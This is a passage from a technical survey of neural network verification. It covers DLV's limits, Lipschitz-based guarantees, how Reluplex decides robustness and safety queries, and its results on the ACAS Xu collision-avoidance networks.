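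The comparison measures DLV only as an attack. When DLV reached its limit without changing an image's label, the researchers counted a failed attack, not a proof of safety. This was right, since 47.7% of the images kept their label when DLV searched 75 dimensions, but only 2% did when it searched 450.

DLV was soon out of date as an attack. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, by Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), three of whom had also worked on DLV, compared it with newer tools by the number of pixels changed. On MNIST, DLV changed 13.0 pixels on average and took 181 seconds, while their own tool, DeepGame, changed 6.1 pixels and took 4.1 seconds.

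### Does DLV find every misclassification?

Huang and colleagues claim that their method, unlike existing ones, guarantees finding adversarial examples if any exist "for the given region and family of manipulations". Extending this guarantee to the whole region relies on Theorem 2, which requires minimal manipulations, and they concede that these are not practical to compute. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska listed the minimality of manipulations among the "local assumptions" on which such guarantees depend.

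In a digital image, changing one pixel by one grey level is a minimal manipulation, because no stored image lies between the original and the result. An exhaustive search in such steps would be conclusive, but even with changes of at most one level per pixel, a digit image has $3^{784}$ variants, the same number that made exhaustive testing infeasible at the outset.

The way out also closes in the hidden layers, where all the reported searches on large networks began, apart from some of the comparisons with attacks. The values there are real numbers, and the ones that actual images produce do not fall on a grid with a spacing of 1. A "safe" verdict from DLV on an image network therefore depends on several things at once:

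- The dimensions that DLV did not select make no difference.
- The features are independent.
- No label changes between the tested points.
- The approximate refinement has lost nothing.

DLV does not check any of these, so its "safe" verdicts are not sound proofs of pointwise robustness. Its adversarial examples are reliable, because running the network confirms them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the full verification procedure is exponential in the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images".

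### The dispute over discretisation

Katz and colleagues raised the main objection to the method of Huang and colleagues when they presented Reluplex. They argue that an UNSAT result from the method holds only assuming that the finite set of points represents the infinite region correctly. Reluplex handles the continuous region directly, and they write that it can guarantee there are "no irregularities hiding between the discrete points".

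Huang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They regard discretisation as reasonable for images, which consist of discrete pixels, and consider the benefits of a continuous treatment "not yet clear", citing the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. They also doubt that encoding a whole network can scale. Reluplex had handled 300 ReLUs, while their MNIST network has 630,016. They note that Reluplex accepts only ReLU activations but grant that it can verify more general properties.

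Katz and colleagues have the better argument about what a "safe" verdict means. In the example at $(3.59, 1.11)$, nine points share a label but the label changes between them, which is the kind of irregularity they describe. The fact that pixels are discrete would answer their objection only if DLV tested every combination of single grey levels, which it cannot do. The linearity argument explains why adversarial examples are common, but it does not show that a coarse grid will hit one whenever one exists. A proof over the continuous region also covers every stored image in it.

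Huang and colleagues were right about how far the tools of 2017 could scale, since no complete verifier then could have encoded VGG16. DLV handled networks of that size by examining only a small selection of changes, so the two groups were comparing a proof about a small network with a partial search of a large one.

### Guarantees from Lipschitz constants

A finite set of points can prove something about a whole region if there is a limit on how fast the network's outputs change. A *Lipschitz constant* is such a limit. For the output $s_c$ of class $c$, it is a number $L_c$ for which

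$$|s_c(x') - s_c(x)| \le L_c\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. Suppose class $c$ leads by a margin $g$ at some input. Moving a distance $r$ away can lower the output of $c$ by at most $L_c r$ and raise that of a rival $k$ by at most $L_k r$. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{g}{\max_{k \ne c}(L_c + L_k)}.$$

Each tested point now covers a ball of inputs around it, and if the balls fill the region, nothing can hide between them.

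The two-input network from the robust-radius example illustrates this. Its scores, $A = 1 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $B = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, both have a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the L∞ norm. A grid with a spacing of 0.15 over the box with $\delta = 0.3$ around $(0.5, 0)$ has $5 \times 5 = 25$ points, and the margin is at least 0.4 at all of them. Every other point of the box lies within 0.075 of a grid point, so its margin is at least $0.4 - 4 \times 0.075 = 0.1$, and the 25 runs of the network prove the label for the entire box.

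Wu and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about the robust radius. For a grid with spacing $\tau$ and $n$ inputs, no point is further from the grid than

$$\frac{\tau}{2} \text{ in L∞}, \qquad \frac{\tau\sqrt{n}}{2} \text{ in L2}, \qquad \frac{n\tau}{2} \text{ in L1}.$$

If the margin at every grid point is large enough to cover this distance, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most that much further away than the true nearest one. However, the margin falls to 0 where two labels meet, so two neighbouring grid points with different labels cannot both have the required margin, except in an exact tie. Read literally, the condition can therefore hold only in a region without adversarial examples, where it proves robustness but there is no distance to an adversarial example to estimate.

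The number of grid points is the other obstacle. With five values per coordinate, the grid has 25 points for two inputs and about $10^{548}$ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In practice, they compute bounds on the radius that tighten as the program runs. They treat the search as a game in which one player picks a feature and the other changes a pixel value within it. They get upper bounds by using Monte Carlo tree search to find close adversarial examples, and lower bounds by searching systematically outwards from the original image.

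For one image of a 4, the L2 radius was between 0.012 and 2.84. The lower bound corresponds to changing a single pixel by three of its 255 grey levels, and the upper bound corresponds to turning eight pixels from black to white. Finding adversarial examples was much easier than ruling them out. On a prize-winning traffic-light classifier with 37,632 input values, changing fewer than five values on average altered the label.

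Ruan and colleagues avoid a fixed grid. Their tool, DeepGO, looks for the lowest margin in the region and places each new test point where the margin could still be lowest. For a single input between $a$ and $b$, it works as follows. If the margin $w$ has the Lipschitz constant $K$, it can fall from either end no faster than a straight line with slope $K$. The two lines meet at the height

$$z = \frac{w(a) + w(b)}{2} - \frac{K(b-a)}{2},$$

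which is a lower bound for the whole interval. DeepGO runs the network at the meeting point, splits the interval there and repeats the step on the part with the lowest bound. It stops when the lowest bound and the lowest margin found so far are close enough.

This would have found the adversarial example that the ladders with a span of 1 missed. The margin there was $|x - 0.5| - 0.1$, which equals 0.4 at both 0 and 1. With $K = 1.2$, the lines meet at the point $(0.5, -0.2)$, so the label might change. DeepGO would test $x = 0.5$ next and find a margin of −0.1.

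The method needs only a Lipschitz constant, so it is not restricted to ReLUs. Ruan and colleagues show that sigmoid and softmax layers also have such constants. The number of test points does not depend on the number of neurons, but it grows with the number of inputs that may change, because DeepGO handles several inputs by nesting one search inside another. If each search takes ten test points, five inputs take 100,000 and ten inputs take ten billion.

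The guarantee also depends on $K$ being large enough. A safe value can be calculated from the weights, but it is often far too large, which slows the search. Ruan and colleagues therefore propose estimating $K$ as the program runs, by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring test points by a factor slightly above 1. They argue that this is safe because the estimate ends up above the true constant as the number of test points goes to infinity, but the program stops after finitely many. In the example, the margins at 0 and 1 are equal, so an estimate from these two points would be 0, and the search could stop without testing any point between them. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same running estimate, with the same justification in the limit.

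## How does Reluplex decide a query?

Reluplex keeps one candidate counterexample and repairs it until it meets every constraint in the query, or until no repair is possible. The candidate assigns a value to every input, score and ReLU in the network, and these values may contradict one another during the repairs. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by adding rules for ReLUs to the simplex method.

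### The simplex method

To check whether a set of linear constraints has a solution, a simplex solver keeps three records:

- The *tableau* is a list of equations, each with a single variable on the left. The variables on the left are *basic* and the others are *non-basic*.
- The *bounds* give each variable $x_i$ a lower limit $l(x_i)$ and an upper limit $u(x_i)$, either of which may be infinite.
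- The *assignment* $\alpha$ gives each variable its current value.

To enter a constraint such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 3$, the solver creates a new basic variable $s$, adds the equation $s = x_1 + x_2$ and sets the lower bound of $s$ to 3. Every variable starts at 0. The equations all hold there because none has a constant term, but some variables may be outside their bounds.

Two operations then change the records. An *update* moves a non-basic variable $x_j$ by some amount $d$ and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it:

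$$\alpha(x_i) := \alpha(x_i) + T_{i,j}\,d,$$

where $T_{i,j}$ is the coefficient of $x_j$ in the equation for $x_i$. A *pivot* swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving the equation for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into the other equations. Neither operation ever breaks an equation.

The solver cannot update a basic variable directly. If a basic variable is too low, the solver looks in its equation for a non-basic variable with *slack*, or room to move in the direction that raises the basic variable. A variable with a positive coefficient has slack if it is below its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient has slack if it is above its lower bound. When the basic variable is too high, the directions are reversed. The solver pivots the two variables and then updates the one that was out of bounds. This may push the other variable out of bounds, in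 which case the solver corrects it later.

The search returns SAT if every variable is within its bounds. It returns UNSAT, by the *failure* rule, if some basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation has the slack to correct it.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, so that $x_1 + x_2 \ge 3$ is impossible. At the start $s$ is 0, which is too low. The solver pivots $s$ with $x_1$, which gives $x_1 = s - x_2$, and updates $s$ to 3. This makes $x_1$ equal to 3, which is too high. The solver then pivots $x_1$ with $x_2$, which gives $x_2 = s - x_1$, and updates $x_1$ to 1. This makes $x_2$ equal to 2, which is also too high. Lowering $x_2$ would require a smaller $s$ or a larger $x_1$, but $s$ is at its lower bound and $x_1$ is at its upper bound, so the failure rule applies. The last equation also proves that the constraints cannot all hold, because it forces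 $x_2$ to be at least $3 - 1 = 2$.

Simplex can loop forever with some choices of which variables to pivot. Bland's rule prevents this by always choosing the eligible variable with the lowest index.

### Two variables for each ReLU

The tableau can represent weighted sums but not ReLUs, so Katz and colleagues give each ReLU two variables. The *backward-facing* variable $b$ is the ReLU's input, which depends on the previous layer. The *forward-facing* variable $f$ is its output, which the next layer uses. The solver keeps a separate list of these pairs, and the tableau does not contain the requirement $f = \max(0, b)$. Simplex can therefore change $b$ and $f$ independently, and a pair may temporarily be *broken*, meaning that it violates this requirement.

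The rest of a robustness query consists of equations and bounds. The box around the original input becomes bounds on the input variables. For a rival class $k$, the condition $s_k \ge s_c$ becomes the equation $r = s_k - s_c$ with a lower bound of 0 on $r$. Biases also become bounds. If a ReLU's input is $b = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3$, the solver adds the equation $a = b - 2x_1 + x_2$ and sets both bounds of $a$ to 3.

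Reluplex keeps the simplex rules for pivots, updates and failure, and adds five more:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{Update}_b$ | The pair is broken, $b$ is non-basic and $\alpha(f) \ge 0$ | $\alpha(b) := \alpha(f)$ |
| $\mathsf{Update}_f$ | The pair is broken and $f$ is non-basic | $\alpha(f) := \max(0, \alpha(b))$ |
| $\mathsf{PivotForRelu}$ | $b$ or $f$ is basic | Pivots it with a non-basic variable in its equation |
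| $\mathsf{ReluSplit}$ | $l(b) < 0 < u(b)$ | Makes two copies of the problem, one with $u(b) := 0$ and one with $l(b) := 0$ |
| $\mathsf{ReluSuccess}$ | All variables are within bounds and $\alpha(f) = \max(0, \alpha(b))$ for every pair | Returns SAT |

$\mathsf{ReluSuccess}$ replaces the success rule of simplex. The two update rules repair a ReLU pair by changing either the input $b$ to match the output $f$ or the output to match the input. They work only on non-basic variables, so when $b$ and $f$ are both basic, $\mathsf{PivotForRelu}$ must first make one of them non-basic.

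These rules state which steps are allowed, but they leave the order open. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) arranges them as a loop:

1. Run simplex on the equations and bounds alone. If it fails, return UNSAT.
2. If no pair is broken, return SAT.
3. Otherwise, choose a broken pair, repair it and go back to step 1.
4. If the solver has already tried to repair that pair too many times, split on it instead and solve both halves.

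Step 1 can safely return UNSAT because it omits the ReLU constraints, and adding constraints to a problem that has no solution cannot give it one.

Katz and colleagues used this order in their implementation, with a limit of five per pair, which they chose by experiment. Each use of $\mathsf{Update}_b$, $\mathsf{Update}_f$ or $\mathsf{PivotForRelu}$ on a pair counts towards the limit. A limit of zero would mean splitting every undecided ReLU that turns out to be broken. The implementation delays splitting because most ReLUs may never need it, as simplex settles them during other steps.

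Some repairs fail even though the rules allow them. Suppose $f$ is basic, with the equation $f = b + t$, and the current values are $b = 0$, $t = 1$ and $f = 1$. $\mathsf{Update}_b$ raises $b$ to 1, but $f$ depends on $b$ and rises to 2, so the two still differ by 1. To prevent this, the textbook requires the solver to pivot $f$ with a variable other than its partner $b$. Pivoting with $t$ gives $t = f - b$, and raising $b$ to 1 then changes $t$ but not $f$. The textbook notes that Katz and colleagues do not state this condition and that omitting it can waste iterations.

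### A run that ends in SAT

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules on a network with one input $x$, two ReLUs and one output $y$. The ReLUs receive $x$ and $-x$, and the output is the sum of the two results. In the tableau, this becomes

$$a_1 = b_1 - x, \qquad a_2 = b_2 + x, \qquad a_3 = y - f_1 - f_2,$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have both bounds set to 0. The query asks whether $x$ can lie in $[0, 1]$ while $y$ lies in $[0.5, 1]$. The forward-facing variables have a lower bound of 0, and the backward-facing variables have no bounds.

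The paper describes the output of this network as identical to its input, which is wrong for negative inputs. For $x = -1$, the ReLUs return 0 and 1, so the output is 1. The network computes

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|.$$

The tableau uses the same weights as Katz and colleagues' diagram of the network, 1 and −1 into the ReLUs and 1 and 1 out of them, so the slip is not in the tableau. An outgoing weight of −1 on the second ReLU would make the output equal the input. The slip does not affect this query, because $x$ cannot be negative.

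The run takes five steps from the starting assignment:

| Step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Update $y$ to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a_3$ is 0.5 |
| Pivot $a_3$ with $f_1$, update $a_3$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | The first pair is broken |
| $\mathsf{Update}_b$ on the first pair | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a_1$ is 0.5 |
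| Pivot $a_1$ with $x$, update $a_1$ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a_2$ is 0.5 |
| Pivot $a_2$ with $b_2$, update $a_2$ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

In the last row every variable is within its bounds. The first ReLU maps 0.5 to 0.5 and the second maps −0.5 to 0, so $\mathsf{ReluSuccess}$ returns SAT with $x = 0.5$ as the solution. The solver worked back from the required output to an input that produces it, without having to assume that either ReLU was active or inactive.

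The solver also happened to choose a pivot that avoided a possible cycle. When $a_1$ was too high, the solver could lower it either by raising $x$ or by lowering $b_1$. If it had pivoted $a_1$ with $b_1$, $b_1$ would have returned to 0 and the first pair would have been broken again, with both of its variables now basic. $\mathsf{PivotForRelu}$ could then swap $b_1$ with $a_1$, restoring the earlier tableau. Another $\mathsf{Update}_b$ would raise $b_1$ to 0.5 again, and the cycle could continue forever. The limit on repairs breaks such cycles, since each pass through this one uses two of the five attempts.

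### A run that ends in UNSAT

Now let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$ and ask whether $y$ can lie in $[1.5, 2]$. Since $y = |x|$ is at most 1, the correct answer is UNSAT.

Calculating bounds from the input to the output does not prove this. Both $b_1 = x$ and $b_2 = -x$ lie between −1 and 1, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and the calculation shows only that their sum is at most 2. It does not use the relation $b_2 = -b_1$, which prevents the two ReLUs from both returning 1.

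Repairs alone do not settle the query either. Simplex may arrive at $x = 1$, with $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = -1$, $f_1 = 1.5$, $f_2 = 0$ and $y = 1.5$. The first pair is broken because $f_1$ should be 1. Lowering $f_1$ to 1 raises $f_2$ to 0.5, since the two must add up to 1.5, and that breaks the second pair. Lowering $f_2$ back to 0 raises $f_1$ to 1.5 again. The surplus of 0.5 moves back and forth between the ReLUs until the first pair has used its five attempts, and Reluplex then splits on it:

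- If the first ReLU is active, then $b_1 \ge 0$ and $f_1 = b_1$. Since $x = b_1$, the input is not negative, so $b_2 = -x$ is at most 0 and $f_2 = 0$. The output is $y = f_1 = x$, which is at most 1.
- If the first ReLU is inactive, then $b_1 \le 0$ and $f_1 = 0$. The input is not positive, so $b_2 = -x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $f_2 = b_2$. The output is $y = f_2 = -x$, which is again at most 1.

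The query requires $y$ to be at least 1.5, so both halves are UNSAT, which makes the whole query UNSAT. Two ReLUs allow four activation patterns, but the solver split only once because the state of the first ReLU determined the state of the second.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes this process as a form of *branch and bound*, which divides a problem into parts and discards those that cannot contain a solution. In Reluplex, a case split is the branching step. The bounding step checks the linear constraints without the ReLUs, a looser version of the problem that takes little computation to check. According to the same paper, Reluplex has no known rule for choosing which part to examine next.

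### Bound tightening

The solver can often fix a ReLU's state without splitting, by deriving tighter bounds from the tableau. For a basic variable $x_i$, each equation gives a lower limit

$$l(x_i) := \sum_{T_{i,j} > 0} T_{i,j}\, l(x_j) + \sum_{T_{i,j} < 0} T_{i,j}\, u(x_j)$$

whenever the right-hand side is higher than the existing lower bound. The rule for upper bounds swaps $l$ and $u$ on the right. These bounds do not depend on the current assignment, so they stay valid while the solver moves variables around within the same branch. Each new bound may tighten others.

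If the new bounds on $b$ exclude one side of 0, the ReLU's state is known and the solver does not need to split on it. A lower bound on $f$ above 0 also proves that the ReLU is active.

The solver can also derive bounds backwards from the output, which is enough to prove the query above UNSAT without a split. Pivoting $a_3$ with $f_1$ gives $f_1 = y - f_2 - a_3$. Since $y$ is at least 1.5 and $f_2$ is at most 1, $f_1$ is at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is active and $x = b_1 \ge 0.5$. By the same argument, $f_2$ is at least 0.5, so the second ReLU is active and $x = -b_2 \le -0.5$. These two bounds on $x$ contradict each other. Whether a real run splits on this query depends on how much the solver tightens bounds before a pair reaches its limit.

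The same technique can prove pointwise robustness. The two-input network from earlier has scores $A = 1 + f_2$ and $B = f_1$, where $b_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $b_2 = x_1 - x_2$. At $(0.5, 0)$ with $\delta = 0.4$, the inputs lie in $[0.1, 0.9]$ and $[-0.4, 0.4]$, so both $b_1$ and $b_2$ lie between −0.3 and 1.3 and neither ReLU's state is certain. A counterexample needs $B \ge A$, which means $f_1 \ge 1 + f_2$. The bounds then tighten as follows:

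1. $f_2$ is at least 0, so $f_1 \ge 1$ and the first ReLU is active. Therefore $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$.
2. $f_1$ is at most 1.3, so $f_2 \le 0.3$.
3. $x_2$ is at most 0.4, so $x_1 \ge 0.6$ and $b_2 = x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.2$. The second ReLU is active too, and $f_2 \ge 0.2$.
4. That raises the requirement on the first ReLU to $f_1 \ge 1.2$, so $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.2$ and $x_1 \ge 0.8$.
5. Now $b_2 \ge 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, so $f_2 \ge 0.4$. But step 2 showed that $f_2 \le 0.3$.

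The contradiction proves that the label stays A throughout the box. The hand proof for this network considered three combinations of ReLU states, but this proof needs no case split because the solver treats the condition for a counterexample as a constraint. That constraint rules out most of the box before the solver has to consider any cases.

Tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex solvers use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile because every ReLU it fixes can save a split. After every pivot, their implementation tightened the bounds of the variable that had just become basic. Every few thousand pivots, it used all the equations in the tableau to tighten bounds. They often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening fixed all the others.

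They also describe a riskier shortcut, *under-approximation*. If the lower bound of $b$ is only slightly below 0, say −0.001, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. This excludes values of $b$ between −0.001 and 0. Any counterexample the solver finds is still genuine, but UNSAT is no longer a proof, because the excluded range might contain a counterexample.

### Conflict analysis and back-jumping

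A *conflict* occurs when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, as happened with $f_2$ above. If the solver has made no splits, the query is UNSAT. Otherwise, the conflict rules out the current combination of assumed ReLU states, and the solver has to go back and change one of them.

Undoing one split at a time can waste a lot of work. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that has made eight nested splits when it finds a conflict that follows from split 5 and does not depend on splits 6, 7 and 8. If the solver changed only split 8, it would reach the same conflict again, and it could do so for as many as seven other combinations of states for the last three ReLUs. *Back-jumping* undoes splits 8, 7 and 6 at once and returns to split 5. This requires *conflict analysis*, a standard technique in SAT and SMT solvers, in which the solver has to track which splits each derived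 bound depends on.

A solver can also reuse the conflicts it finds through *conflict-driven clause learning*, the usual SMT technique of adding each conflict to the formula as a new clause. *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that does this. If the solver finds that ReLU 3 cannot be active while ReLU 7 is inactive, it adds the clause "ReLU 3 is inactive or ReLU 7 is active". The clause then applies in every later branch, including branches that reach the same combination by a different route. Back-jumping alone only helps the solver leave the current branch.

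A clause that mentions fewer ReLUs is more useful because it rules out more combinations of ReLU states. Finding a small set of states that causes a conflict takes extra work. According to *PICID*, earlier verifiers either solved many additional linear programs to find such sets or did not use the standard SMT architecture. *PICID* instead derives its clauses from proofs that the conflicting branches are UNSAT, so each clause comes with a proof.

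*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query in the next. This is sound when the new query is a *refinement* of the old one, meaning that it only adds restrictions. A binary search for the robust radius produces such queries whenever it moves to a smaller box. If two ReLU states cannot occur together in the box with $\delta = 0.05$, they cannot occur together in the box with $\delta = 0.025$ inside it. The reverse does not hold, so clauses from a small box cannot be reused in a larger one. At each step of the new search, a SAT solver checks the current ReLU states against the inherited clauses and either rejects the branch or derives further states that the clauses force.

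### Why the verdicts are correct

The soundness proof for Reluplex treats the two verdicts separately. For SAT, it shows that the final assignment satisfies the whole original query. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, and updates keep the assignment consistent with them, so the final assignment satisfies the original equations. Bounds only become tighter, so an assignment within the final bounds is also within the original ones. The list of ReLU pairs never changes, and $\mathsf{ReluSuccess}$ checks every pair.

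For UNSAT, suppose that the query does have a solution, $\alpha^*$. Katz and colleagues show that no sequence of steps can remove it from every branch:

- Pivots, updates and repairs do not change any bounds, so they cannot exclude $\alpha^*$.
- A derived bound follows from an equation that $\alpha^*$ satisfies, so $\alpha^*$ respects it.
- A split puts $\alpha^*$ in at least one half, because its value for $b$ is either at least 0 or at most 0.
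- The failure rule cannot apply in a branch that contains $\alpha^*$. If a basic variable is below its lower bound, $\alpha^*$ gives it a higher value. Some variable in its equation must therefore have a more helpful value in $\alpha^*$ than it has now. That value is within bounds, so the variable has slack.

If the query has a solution, at least one branch never ends in UNSAT, so if every branch ends in UNSAT, the query has no solution.

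To prove that Reluplex is complete, Katz and colleagues need only one strategy that always reaches an answer. They choose the crudest one, which first splits on every undecided ReLU and then runs simplex with Bland's rule in each branch. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, each branch should be a linear problem, which simplex decides in finitely many steps.

This argument has a gap. The printed version of $\mathsf{ReluSplit}$ changes only the bounds of $b$, so nothing in the tableau forces $f$ to equal $b$ in the active half or 0 in the inactive half. In the active half of the UNSAT example, the values $x = b_1 = 0.5$, $b_2 = -0.5$, $f_1 = y = 1.5$ and $f_2 = 0$ satisfy every equation and every bound, even though $f_1 \neq \max(0, b_1)$. The failure rule can therefore never apply in that half, and with only the printed rules, the solver could never reach UNSAT on this query.

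The textbook's version of the split repairs this by adding the equation $f = b$ in the active half and $f = 0$ in the inactive half, as the worked run above did. A later version of the calculus also includes both equations in the rule. With them, any solution to the linear problem in a fully split branch satisfies the ReLU constraints, so the completeness proof holds. The weaker rule is still sound, because its weakness can only prevent a verdict.

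The lazy strategy that Reluplex uses in practice also terminates. Simplex with Bland's rule always terminates, so each pass through step 1 of the loop does too. The solver attempts to repair each pair at most five times before splitting on it, and after the split the pair cannot break again. A network with $n$ ReLUs therefore needs at most $5n$ repair attempts and $n$ nested splits along any one branch, or 1,500 attempts and 300 splits for a collision-avoidance network. The number of branches can still grow as $2^n$, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

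### Which queries Reluplex accepts

The calculus needs piecewise linear activation functions, so Reluplex cannot verify the sigmoid networks of Pulina and Tacchella exactly. Convolutional layers cause no difficulty in principle because they compute weighted sums, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds a framework for convolutional networks on the same algorithm. Katz and colleagues expected the approach to extend to other piecewise linear functions, such as *max-pooling*, which passes on the largest of several values. A maximum can in fact be written with a ReLU,

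$$\max(p, q) = q + \max(0, p - q),$$

so the existing rules can already handle it at the cost of extra ReLUs.

The property must also be linear, which excludes L2 regions. Pointwise robustness only requires comparing pairs of output scores, and these comparisons are linear. A requirement about confidence is harder to express because many classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which uses exponentials. With more than two classes, a condition such as "the probability of class A is at least 0.9" is generally not linear in the scores. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the label.

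The calculus also handles only constraints that must all hold together. A SAT solver therefore has to choose among the rival classes and pass each combination of constraints to Reluplex, unless the user splits the query by rival class. This is why Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to work inside an SMT solver, where the same SAT solver can also manage the case splits on ReLUs.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the implementation uses floating-point numbers for speed, so rounding errors could lead to a wrong verdict even though the rules are sound. Verifiers also still assume an ideal mathematical version of the network, while the deployed program rounds its results at every layer, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes.

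## What did Reluplex prove, and at what cost?

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most of their queries concerned flight safety, and a smaller set concerned pointwise robustness. Individual proofs took between one second and just over two days.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses seven quantities to advise an aircraft whether to turn. Five of them are the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can keep its course, weak left and weak right, which mean a turn at 1.5° per second, and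 strong left and strong right, which mean a turn at 3° per second.

The original design stored its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified avionics hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with a single network and then, to make lookups faster, with an array of 45 networks that needs less than 3 MB. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, for the time to loss of vertical separation. It takes the remaining five variables as inputs, has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and outputs a score for each of five advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

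A network also interpolates between the table's entries, which sometimes gives better advisories than the table did.

### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They chose two of the 45 networks arbitrarily and wrote eight queries, each asking whether some output could reach a given value. All eight were satisfiable. Each solver had four hours:

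| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries that Gurobi solved. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it could avoid case splits and otherwise timed out.

The comparison supports only the conclusion that none of these solvers, used in the obvious way, could reliably handle networks of this size. Its queries were satisfiable, so a solver needed to find only one example, and the results provide no evidence about how well the solvers prove that no example exists. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, while Reluplex used floating-point numbers. Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, so part of the gap comes from the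 arithmetic rather than the algorithm.

Gurobi may have been at a disadvantage because of the way the researchers encoded each ReLU. For a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y \ge 0$, they used two 0-or-1 variables with $b_{\text{on}} + b_{\text{off}} = 1$, a very large constant $M$ and the constraints

$$|x - y| \le M\,b_{\text{off}}, \qquad y \le M\,b_{\text{on}}, \qquad x \le M\,b_{\text{on}}.$$

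The absolute value stands for two linear constraints. If $b_{\text{on}} = 1$, the constraints force $y = x$. If $b_{\text{off}} = 1$, they force $y = 0$ and $x \le 0$. Before splitting, however, a mixed-integer solver lets the two variables take fractional values. At $x = 0$, where the true output is 0, setting both to 0.5 allows any $y$ up to $M/2$, which is 500 when $M = 1{,}000$. If $x$ is known to lie between −1 and 1, then $M = 1$ is large enough, and the highest $y$ falls to 0.5. Unless Gurobi tightened the constants itself, its constraints barely limited a ReLU's output until it split on that ReLU. A smaller $M$ for each ReLU might have made the comparison closer.

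### Ten safety properties

The main experiment covered ten requirements for the advisories. For each one, Reluplex searched for an input that violated it, so UNSAT means that the property holds. The times and splits are totals over all the networks in a row:

| | Requirement | Networks | Verdict | Time (s) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
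| | | 4 | Timed out | – | – |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 1 | UNSAT | 463 | 88,388 |
| | | 35 | SAT | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 58,914 |
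| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after a weak right: strong left | 1 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 88,520 |

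Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, counting each network separately, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. The finished runs took about ten days of computing in total. Property 4 took five minutes per network on average, property 1 took 2.7 hours, and property 6 took 50 hours for its single network. The average depth of nested splits ranged from 21 to 69 across properties, so even the hard queries left most of the 300 ReLUs unsplit.

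The 35 violations of property 2 did not lead to a repair. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn for every network tested on this property. This explains why a turn can score better than clear of conflict even when the intruder is far away. It less clearly explains the actual violations, in which clear of conflict scored no better than any of the four turns, including those in the opposite direction to the previous one. A SAT verdict shows only that the network does not meet the written requirement, and people then have to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

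For property 8, Reluplex found a fault in the network, whose advisory differed from the lookup table's on at least one input. This discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

### How much each property covers

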